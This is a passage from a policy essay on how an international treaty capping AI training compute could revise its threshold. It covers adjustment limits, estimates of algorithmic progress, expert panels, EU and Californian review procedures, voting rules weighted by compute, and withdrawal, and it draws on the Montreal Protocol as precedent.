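Limits on ozone-depleting substances have mostly moved toward zero, but a compute threshold may have to fall as algorithms improve or rise as it covers more harmless models. It could also be raised if society had learned to cope with a capability that used to be dangerous.

Experts already disagree about whether compute thresholds should go up or down. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower figure would catch too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The same year, Scher and colleagues proposed a ban at 10²⁴. The EU needs a list of models short enough for its staff to evaluate, while Scher and colleagues want a margin of safety, so a shortage of evaluators would not justify raising the threshold for a ban.

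The drafters could choose among three kinds of clause.

| Votes may | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only lower the threshold | Companies can't lobby to have the ban weakened by a vote | An excessive cut is very hard to undo |
| Lower or raise it freely | The parties can correct any mistake | One meeting could make the ban meaningless |
| Move it by limited steps | Legislatures know the most that a vote can do | The threshold may fall behind the technology |

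If a vote can only tighten the threshold, the parties could become reluctant to tighten it at all. Suppose they cut it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ and then found that they had banned a lot of useful medical models. They would need an amendment to reverse the cut. Until every state had ratified the amendment, companies in the states that had could train up to 10²⁵, while companies in the rest would still be limited to 10²⁴.

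Exemptions could solve some of this without raising the compute limit. *Article IV* of a similar draft treaty, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the treaty's council allow larger training runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. But exemptions can be large, as they were for methyl bromide.

The best of the three options seems to be letting the parties move the threshold by a limited step in either direction, with a larger step allowed downward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a threshold set too low would give up a great deal of value, but thinks one set too high would be very dangerous. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. If that is even roughly right, the parties should be able to lower the threshold faster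 than they can raise it. The downward step also has to be large enough to keep up with falling compute requirements. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate the institute suspects is too low, a rule that lets the parties only halve the threshold each year would never catch up.

There should also be a floor below which a vote cannot lower the threshold, because lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller data centres. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. In the same time, a data centre with 1,000 H100s, which satellites may miss, could reach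 10²⁴.

A floor of 10²³ FLOP is defensible. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a cluster would take at least 73 days to reach 10²³. Enforcing a much lower limit would require inspecting very small clusters, which states should have to agree to separately. The floor is still low enough to worry some legislatures. The institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the parties could eventually ban runs costing roughly $100,000, which many universities could afford.

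### Sample wording

The following clause combines these choices. It sets only the scope of the power and leaves the voting rule and the timetable to other clauses.

> "Training compute" means all operations, at any time, that change a model's parameters or produce training inputs specific to that model. The Parties may by adjustment change (a) the compute threshold; (b) the weight of any type of operation within that definition, each weight being one when this Treaty enters into force; and (c) the methods for measuring training compute. Adjustments taking effect within any twelve-month period may not together reduce the threshold to less than one-tenth of its value at the start of that period, or raise it to more than twice that value. No adjustment may set the threshold below 10²³ FLOP or above 10²⁶ FLOP. In applying these limits, the Parties shall treat a change in a weight or a measuring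 method as the change in the threshold that would have the same effect on the training runs it affects most. Where an adjustment lowers the threshold, any person may continue to use a model that exceeds the new threshold if its training complied with this Treaty and began before the Parties adopted the adjustment. Further training of that model after the adjustment enters into force may not exceed one-tenth of the new threshold in total. The Parties may limit the compute used to run models, the size of computing clusters or the measured capabilities of models only by amendment.

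## Timing revisions to keep up with AI

The Montreal Protocol's 1997 adjustment became binding nearly 15 months after the deadline for proposals. A delay like that does little harm when the limit is on a chemical, but algorithmic progress would weaken a compute threshold while the parties waited.

### The cost of a delay

Let g be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Let L be the number of years between the evidence for a new threshold and the day it takes effect. If the parties simply adopt the number that the evidence supported, then on that day the threshold is too high by a factor of:

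g^L

Fifteen months is about 1.2 years. A development that just misses the deadline for proposals has to wait for the next annual meeting, which raises L to about 2.2 years.

| | L = 1.2 years | L = 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 3.7 times too high | 11 times too high |
| g = 10 | 16 times too high | 158 times too high |

Suppose researchers discover that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can help someone design a pandemic virus, and a government proposes a ban at that level. In the mildest case in the table, developers need only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same ability by the time the ban takes effect. In the worst case, they need 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the floor of 10²³ in the previous section's sample clause, so the parties could not lower the threshold far enough by vote to cover such a model.

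The longer lag would recur even if the parties revised the threshold every year. The evidence behind the threshold would be 1.2 years old when a revision took effect and 2.2 years old just before the next one. At g = 10, the threshold would always be between 16 and 158 times too high.

The parties can do better by aiming ahead. If they divide the threshold by their best guess of g^L, the remaining error depends only on how wrong the guess is:

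(actual g ÷ assumed g)^L

Assuming that g is 3 when it is actually 10 makes the threshold 14 times too high after 2.2 years, compared with 158 times if growth is ignored. The opposite error makes it 14 times too low, which bans many harmless models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a rough allowance for growth when it chose its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since it expected one or two years to pass before its draft agreement took effect. A good estimate of g therefore matters at least as much as a fast procedure for revising the threshold.

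### How fast the compute requirement is falling

For some time the standard estimate of g was 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. The newer estimates are further apart.

Three of the estimates come from outside the usual research papers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) reviews the evidence again. Patel and Han (2026) ran their own small experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The other two estimates, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficiency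 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), are mainly about the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Source | Estimate of g | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 | About 3 | Not given here | Falling price of running open models at a fixed score, minus cheaper hardware |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | Trend in the least compute that reached each capability level |
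| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | Judgment after a review of earlier estimates |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | About 1.9 | Not given here | Small models trained with each year's public methods and data |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | About 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | One estimate for running models, pooled with three for training |

MIRI's method, the most direct, draws a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. The median slope across capability levels gives an annual factor of 16, and an average weighted by the author's own judgment gives 60. But each line has few models on it, which can produce absurd results. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with around a fifth of the compute. As an annual rate, that would be 5¹², or about 240 million. The gap is much more likely to reflect a difference between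 the two companies than a month of progress.

Ho's figure of 10 includes post-training, for which there is very little public data. He admits that the figure might change from one day to the next.

Patel and Han combined the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. This rate could be too low for large models, because some improvements help more at larger scales. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

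If much of the measured progress came from ever larger training runs, a compute ban that caps their size should slow it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once training compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

Relying on this would be rash. Most of the gains Patel and Han measured came from data, at a scale far below any proposed ceiling. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation reduces the compute needed for capabilities that already exist, which is what g measures, though it doesn't let a small model surpass its teacher. Many large open models are already available as teachers.

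The value of g may differ between abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If the parties mainly fear one ability, such as biological weapons design or automated AI research, they need to know how fast the compute needed for that ability is falling, and a general average could mislead them badly.

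Values of 3 and 10 seem reasonable for planning, but neither is a safe upper limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. With a value of 60, even the shorter ozone timetable would leave a threshold about 136 times too high.

### The 2026 drop in pretraining loss

In November 2026, new data suggested that progress had sped up sharply. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll, a Swedish technology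 news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

This does not mean that g is seven times higher, because loss falls both when developers improve their methods and when they use more compute. g measures only the improvement in methods. Suppose a company's new model performs as if it had a hundred times the compute of last year's. The company may have used ten times as much compute with g at 10, or 33 times as much with g at 3. We can't tell which from release dates and losses alone.

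The break may have a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

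Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR.

So METR's analysis does not give a new value for g, though it doesn't rule out a higher one. It does show how late the evidence can arrive. The trend broke in February, and outsiders learned of it in November because OpenAI chose to publish its figures. If g is 10, those nine months would make a threshold more than five times too high before any government had drafted a proposal.

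### Who would assess the evidence

The parties to the Montreal Protocol get their evidence from three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the chemicals that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how increased ultraviolet radiation affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes for the damaging chemicals, including their cost. Each panel produces a full assessment about every four years. The technology panel also reports annually and answers specific questions from the parties.

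The members are experts who serve in a personal capacity. The technology panel and its committees include people from the chemical and equipment industries as well as academics and officials. Including industry members creates conflicts of interest, but it also gives the parties advice from people who know whether a substitute works in a factory.

The panels' findings have often preceded an adjustment. In 1991 the scientists reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions in spring and summer too, and the technology panel concluded that developed countries could eliminate nearly all their use of the controlled substances between 1995 and 1997. A year later, in Copenhagen, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs earlier, by 1996.

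The parties have been slower to act on small changes in the science, which may have been wise. In 1995 they set methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential at 0.6, in line with the latest scientific assessment. The 1998 assessment lowered the estimate to 0.4, but the parties kept the treaty's figure at 0.6, and by 2010 the estimate was back up to 0.66. Estimates of g vary far more. If the parties to an AI treaty moved the threshold after every new study, they would often have to reverse their decisions.

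A four-year cycle would be far too slow for compute, though. Over four years, the requirement falls by a factor of 81 if g is 3, and by a factor of 10,000 if g is 10. An AI panel would need to report at least once a year.

Several existing bodies could do part of this job. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The EU has a panel of independent experts to help enforce the AI Act.

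| Body | Mandate | Frequency | Access to developers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Assess science, effects and substitutes, so that the parties can review the controls | Every four years; technology panel annually | Industry members, and data that parties must report |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies | Roughly annual, with updates | No power to demand it |
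| UN scientific panel | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policies | Annual | No power to demand it |
| EU scientific panel | Advise on general-purpose models and warn of systemic risks | As needed | Can ask the Commission to request it |

The International AI Safety Report is closest in subject, and the UN panel has the better claim to represent the world. But neither is tasked with advising on a particular threshold, and both depend mostly on what companies and researchers choose to publish. The EU panel has a way to obtain confidential data, but the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept a body that answers to the EU.

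Access to data matters more than the choice of panel. Estimates of g differ so much largely because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement and measure how much worse the model gets. Most outsiders can't afford these studies at large scale. A treaty could also require developers to give the panel their compute figures and test results in confidence. The panel should then publish its estimate of g but not the methods behind the gains, since describing an efficient training method would help others adopt it.

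### Revision under EU and Californian law

The AI Act gives the European Commission a faster procedure than the ozone treaty's. Under Article 51(3), the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission has no fixed date by which it must review the threshold. By April 2026 it had not used this procedure, although the threshold dated from the political agreement of December 2023. Over the three years after that agreement, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold if g is 3, and a thousandfold if it is 10.

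Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. The regulator would consider how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. The recommendation is their own, not the Commission's.

They also suggest a threshold that updates automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would suit their aim of finding the ten or twenty most advanced models, but a limit on capability would need to fall over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold tied to them would be 25 times higher after two years, while one that tracked a fixed capability would be one-ninth as high at g = 3.

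The same formula would give even stranger results as a ban, because each update would cut the limit at least tenfold. If no one may train above 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest legal run is at most 10²⁵, so the next limit would be at most 10²⁴, and the one after that at most 10²³.

California's 2025 law requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether definitions such as "frontier model", which contains the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, still fit the technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass into law, and the review has not yet led to a change in the threshold. The Commission can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so. An AI treaty should set a review deadline and include the power to change the threshold.

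### Ways to shorten the cycle

The easiest delay to shorten is the eleven weeks between the 1997 meeting and the depositary's notice, which a treaty could require within a week. At g = 10, those eleven weeks alone would make a threshold about 60 per cent too high. Cutting the two six-month periods to three months each would save more time, especially if the parties also met twice a year.

| Procedure | L | Error at g = 3 | Error at g = 10 |
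|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone timetable | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 3.7 to 11 times | 16 to 158 times |
| Two three-month periods, one meeting a year | 0.5 to 1.5 years | 1.7 to 5.2 times | 3.2 to 32 times |
| Two three-month periods, two meetings a year | 0.5 to 1 year | 1.7 to 3 times | 3.2 to 10 times |

Shorter notice before the meeting would mostly hurt governments, whose ministries use that time to consult companies, universities and other ministries. Countries with few AI experts need the time most. Without enough of it to form a view, they might abstain or vote with a larger ally.

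The cut to the second period, between adoption and entry into force, would affect developers. The sample clause allows a company that began a training run before the vote very little further training once the new limit applies. Since the largest runs rarely last more than six months, the ozone treaty's six-month period would give nearly every such company time to finish. Under a three-month period, a six-month run that began just before the vote would have to stop halfway. The parties could let it finish, but then some models above the new limit would appear months after the limit took effect.

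**Extraordinary meetings** would help with developments that just miss the annual deadline. The Montreal Protocol allows one at any party's request if a third of the parties support it within six months. But a proposed adjustment still needs six months' notice, so under the ozone rules an extraordinary meeting could at best cut L from 2.2 years to about 1.2. The ozone parties have held extraordinary meetings on methyl bromide exemptions and a committee seat, but never to adopt an adjustment. An AI treaty could let its expert panel call such meetings directly. But each extra meeting takes money and staff time, and poor countries would be the most likely to miss it.

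**Provisional emergency changes** are the only remedy that works within weeks. A small council, acting on the panel's advice, could lower the threshold immediately, subject to confirmation by all the parties. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs provides a precedent. It lets the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs require every party to control a new substance provisionally while the Commission decides whether to control it.

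The emergency limit has to last until a normal adjustment can replace it. With the ozone treaty's two six-month periods, that means more than a year, which is a long time for a decision by a few governments to stand unconfirmed. With two three-month periods, eight months would probably be enough. Even so, a company could be unable to use its largest cluster for the work it was built to do. If 10,000 chips each rent for $2 an hour, leaving them idle costs $480,000 a day, although the company could use them for smaller models or rent them out. To limit abuse, the council should not be able to raise the threshold, and should have to publish its reasons as far as security allows.

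**A limit on loss** would avoid some revisions. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the parties would not have to lower the limit whenever pretraining became more efficient. Developers can also forecast loss before training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz warns that differences in data and in how models divide up text make losses hard to compare between companies. For now, loss would work better as evidence for the panel than as a legal limit.

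A schedule of reductions written into the original treaty would probably do the most to keep a compute threshold up to date. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set out its CFC cuts in advance and let the parties cancel the last one by a vote. A compute treaty could divide its threshold by three every year unless the parties decided otherwise. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If it needed to fall tenfold each year (g = 10), it would then be 37 times too high, compared with a thousand times too high if nobody had revised it. If it only needed to halve each year (g = 2), it would be 3.4 times too low, and the parties could pause the cuts.

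The schedule shifts the burden of winning a majority from governments that want a reduction to those that want to stop one. The ozone parties avoid votes, and if an AI treaty's members did the same, a fixed threshold would stay where it was while algorithms improved. Legislatures could also see the planned reductions before ratifying the treaty, and developers would know years ahead which training runs would become illegal. But whenever progress was slower than expected, some harmless models would be banned until the parties agreed to a pause.

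Even a schedule works only until the threshold reaches the sample clause's floor of 10²³. A threshold that starts at 10²⁵ gets there in a little over four years if it falls by a factor of three each year, or in two years if it falls by a factor of ten. To go lower, the parties would need an amendment and some way of inspecting much smaller clusters.

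## Choosing a voting rule that leading AI states might accept

Even if a treaty lowers its compute threshold on a fixed schedule, the parties need a way to pause the schedule or go beyond it. For such changes, the Montreal Protocol requires the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties. A few countries hold most of the world's AI compute, so copying this rule could let states with almost no compute set limits for the one state that has most of it.

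### How AI compute is divided

The latest national estimates date from October 2026 and rely on customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18 per cent for everyone else. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same figures, puts the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones.

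Other ways of counting give different results, especially for China.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned by companies, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

The cluster figures come from an older count by Epoch AI. The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American ownership figure covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

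The Chinese numbers are also the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

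If compute determines votes, the treaty also has to specify which state each machine counts toward. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, point out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. If an American company rented its data centre in Norway to a French developer, three governments could claim the votes. Location is probably the best basis for assigning them, since the host government is the one that can send in inspectors.

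### One proposal under three voting rules

Suppose the hypothetical sixty-party treaty includes every country with much compute. Ten parties are compute-rich. The United States has 72 per cent of the parties' compute, China has 10 per cent, and eight others have 2 per cent each. The other fifty parties are compute-poor and share the remaining 2 per cent. The American and Chinese figures follow the estimates above, and the rest are made up for the example.

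A government proposes to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties fail to reach consensus, so they vote. The proposal gets 48 votes for and 12 against, and the United States votes against it.

| Rule | Result | Who can block when everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of parties | Passes, with 48 votes when it needs 40 | Any 21 states |
| Two-thirds of parties, with at least half of all compute | Fails, because the 48 have less than 28% of compute | Any 21 states, or the United States alone |
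| Two-thirds of parties, with a majority of each group | Passes unless at least four other compute-rich states also vote against | Any 21 states, or any five compute-rich states |

Under the plain two-thirds rule, forty states that together hold 1.6 per cent of the compute could adopt the new threshold by themselves. Governments with large AI industries are unlikely to accept such a rule.

The second rule follows the 1987 ozone model, which required the states in favour to account for half of all consumption. No single country consumed half of the world's CFCs at the time, so the big consumers had to act together to block a proposal. Applied to compute, the same test would give the United States a veto on its own. It would not give China one, because any proposal with American support would pass. To give China a veto as well, the drafters would have to require more than 90 per cent of compute.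 Any five of the eight middle states could then also block a proposal together, and China would lose its veto if its share turned out to be 9 per cent.

The double majority has the opposite problem. It gives each state one vote within its group, so the United States has one vote in ten among the compute-rich. If the United States, China and two of the middle states voted no, the other six would still form a majority of the group. States with 14 per cent of the compute could then impose a limit on states with 86 per cent. The separate majority of compute-poor states has no effect when every state votes. Even with all ten compute-rich states in favour, a proposal needs thirty of the fifty others to reach forty votes, and thirty is already a majority of the compute-poor.

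The drafters could adjust how many states are needed to block a decision by changing the size of the compute-rich group. Blocking takes five states in a group of ten, two in a group of four, and one in a group of two. A double majority with only the United States and China in the compute-rich group gives each of them a veto.

They could also weight the votes within the group, as the 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement does (Bélanger and Morin 2023, *Treaty amendment procedures*). Under that agreement, producer countries together hold 1,000 votes and consumer countries together hold another 1,000. Each country's votes depend partly on its share of the timber market. An amendment needs two-thirds of the producers' votes and 60 per cent of the consumers' votes, cast by at least half the members of each group.

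The ten compute-rich states might share 1,000 votes, half divided equally and half in proportion to compute. The United States would get about 417, China 101 and the others 60 each. If an adjustment needed 60 per cent of these votes, the United States could block it alone, because the other nine states would have 583. If it needed a simple majority, the United States would need the support of either China or two of the other states. China would need either the United States or seven of the other eight. China is therefore likely to see any weighting by compute that satisfies the United States as one-sided.

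### Opt-out procedures and small councils

An opt-out procedure lets states adopt a change without binding those that object. Under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention on ozone, a change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that hasn't objected. If the sixty-party treaty worked this way, the 48 states could adopt the lower threshold and the United States could object. The new limit would then cover less than 28 per cent of the compute.

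The usual measure of such a split understates the damage. Bélanger and Morin suggest treating a treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of states. Sixty parties make 1,770 pairs, and one objector exempts 59 of them from the new rule, or about 3 per cent. But if that objector is the United States, 72 per cent of the compute is exempt. Developers elsewhere could also rent American data centres for training runs their own governments had banned, and some of the 48 might then object too, to protect their companies.

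Opting out can also become routine. The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. It began with 12, and its parties later added 20. At the time of the survey, China had accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none.

One advantage of opt-outs, though, is that a state that objects to the new threshold is still bound by the old one. The United States would still have to ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and admit inspectors, whereas leaving the treaty would free it from all of its obligations. For a small reduction in the threshold, an opt-out could easily be the safer choice. Opt-outs also put governments with few diplomats at a disadvantage, because a state that misses the deadline to object is bound by the new threshold.

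At the other extreme, the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a small council, initially the United States and China. The head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus. The same two governments can also amend the main text without anyone else's ratification. Under Article XIV of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the executive council can change definitions and methods, but a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others consider it, and a single rejection defeats it.

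The two-member council is fast, and it gives both leading states complete protection. In the sixty-party example, the votes of the other 58 wouldn't matter, and the American objection would defeat the proposal. But the council could also impose a change that all 58 opposed. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easiest to change when few parties have to approve, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states. They may be right that those states would join, but it is harder to see why the other compute-rich states would enforce rules they had no part in making, and the treaty depends on them to inspect data centres on their own territory.

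### How rare binding majority decisions are

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. They found that 335 had amendment provisions, which contained 491 separate procedures, and they sorted nearly all of these procedures into four types.

| Type | How it works | Procedures | Median parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
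| Hard Veto | Every state must agree before anything changes | 166 (33.8%) | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Every state must agree to adopt the change, but it binds only those that accept it | 100 (20.4%) | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | A majority can adopt the change, and the others can stay out of it | 193 (39.3%) | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | A majority can adopt the change, and the others must accept it or leave | 30 (6.1%) | 30 | 1.40 |

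In 14 of the 30 Hard Majority procedures, a state that doesn't accept the change automatically ceases to be a party. Only the other 16, about 3 per cent of all the procedures counted, can bind a state that neither agreed nor left. Most of those cover minor matters or states with little at stake. The few that could impose something important include the one in the African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty, and nobody had ever amended any of the treaties containing them.

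The survey probably understates how common binding majority decisions are. If it had counted Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, that last finding would not have held, since the ozone parties had used the clause at six meetings by 2015. The survey probably missed the clause because it covered amendments, and the Protocol calls such changes adjustments. Other treaties may contain similar powers under other names. Still, clauses that let a majority bind everyone are clearly unusual, and the survey found no trend towards more of them.

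It also found that unequal treaties tend to protect the veto. Bélanger and Morin measured inequality by taking the richest member's share of the members' total GDP and subtracting the share it would have if all were equally rich. A quarter of the treaties with Hard Veto procedures scored above 0.51, while for the other types the top quarter began at 0.30 or lower. If compute replaces GDP in the formula, the sixty-party treaty scores:

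0.72 − 1/60 ≈ 0.70

That score is well into the range where states usually insist on unanimity. Measured by GDP, the same treaty would score perhaps 0.25 to 0.3, which is much less unusual. Compute seems the better measure because it determines who would bear the burden of a new limit.

Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have Hard Veto procedures, while China's treaties more often have Soft Majority ones. China's pattern may reflect the size of the treaties it joins rather than a preference for majority voting. It mostly joins very large treaties, and large treaties tend not to have a veto, whoever their members are.

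One of the 16 exceptions is a security treaty, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A majority of its parties can adopt an amendment that binds all of them, including states that never accepted it, but only if the three original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, all agree. The treaty is therefore a precedent for majority rule over a dangerous technology, with a veto for each of the leading powers.

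### Would a major power agree to be outvoted?

There are good reasons to expect leading AI states to refuse to be bound by a majority vote. A government that loses a vote on training compute may believe it has lost a military advantage, whereas losing a vote on refrigerants means paying for new equipment. A rival could also vote for a lower threshold regardless of the safety risk, because it would stop the leader first and let others catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An American president would find it hard to assure the Senate that no rival would vote this way.

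Supporters can reply that a state consents in advance when it ratifies the clause. Legal scholars disagree about how much that consent should count. Bélanger and Morin cite several who worry that states could end up with obligations they never accepted, including A. O. Adede, who wrote about shipping treaties in 1976, and Curtis Bradley, who wrote in 2006 about amendments that take effect without ratification. On the other side, they cite Andrew Guzman's 2011 article *Against Consent*. Guzman argues, roughly, that if every state must agree, any state that would lose from a change can block it, even when the others would gain far more.

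The disagreement is about what a state consents to. If a state consents to the procedure, it has agreed to the result even when outvoted, much as a citizen accepts an election. If it must consent to each obligation, a vote cannot replace ratification. Bélanger and Morin lean towards the second view, since they describe an outvoted state as bound by something it did not consent to, even though it ratified the voting clause. They also distinguish consent from control, a state's power over what happens to the treaty as a whole. Under an opt-out procedure, a state gives up control but can still withhold its consent.

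Advance consent is more convincing when the clause is narrow. Under the sample clause on the scope of votes, the parties could not set the threshold below 10²³ FLOP or cut it more than tenfold in a year. A legislature could use those limits to decide whether the worst case was acceptable. But it would have to guess what a training run of 10²³ FLOP might be worth in ten years. A later government could also escape the clause only by leaving the treaty.

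Another reply is that the parties would seek consensus first, as the ozone parties do. This is reassuring about most decisions, but a defence ministry will ask what happens when consensus fails, and the ozone record contains no example of that.

Giving the leading states the power to block changes answers their objection directly, but the treaty then cannot overrule the states that matter most. This is still considerably better than consensus. Under consensus, each of sixty governments can hold up a change or demand something for its support, whereas if only two have that power, the other 58 need allies to block anything.

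A major power may also demand less protection if it is more afraid of the risks. Finke argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and that they might otherwise have rejected inspections as an intrusion. A government willing to ban its own companies' largest training runs would presumably already be alarmed. But it would have negotiated the first threshold itself, and agreeing to a known limit is easier than agreeing to whatever limit a majority prefers later.

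### What it would cost to leave

Finally, an outvoted state can withdraw. Article 19 of the Montreal Protocol lets a party do so without giving a reason, by notifying the depositary in writing once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limits. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. None of the 198 parties has withdrawn.

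An objecting state can withdraw before an adjustment has much effect on it. A government that gave notice on the day the parties adopted the 1997 adjustments would have been bound by them for about 15 weeks, from June to September 1998, and would have left before the first methyl bromide cut applied.

Under the faster timetable suggested for compute, a new threshold would apply about three months after the vote. With a one-year notice period, the objector would have to obey it for about nine months. Finke recommends four months' notice, which would reduce that to less than a month. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be free to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building one. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

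A short notice period for withdrawal makes the treaty easier to join, but it also makes it easier for a state to avoid the result of a vote by leaving. Drafters who want the vote to count should probably keep the full year's notice and rely on the emergency procedure to deal with an outside competitor. They should also state the right to withdraw explicitly. Without such a clause, as Finke explains, the general law of treaties allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, if the parties intended a right to withdraw, or if the nature of the treaty implies one.

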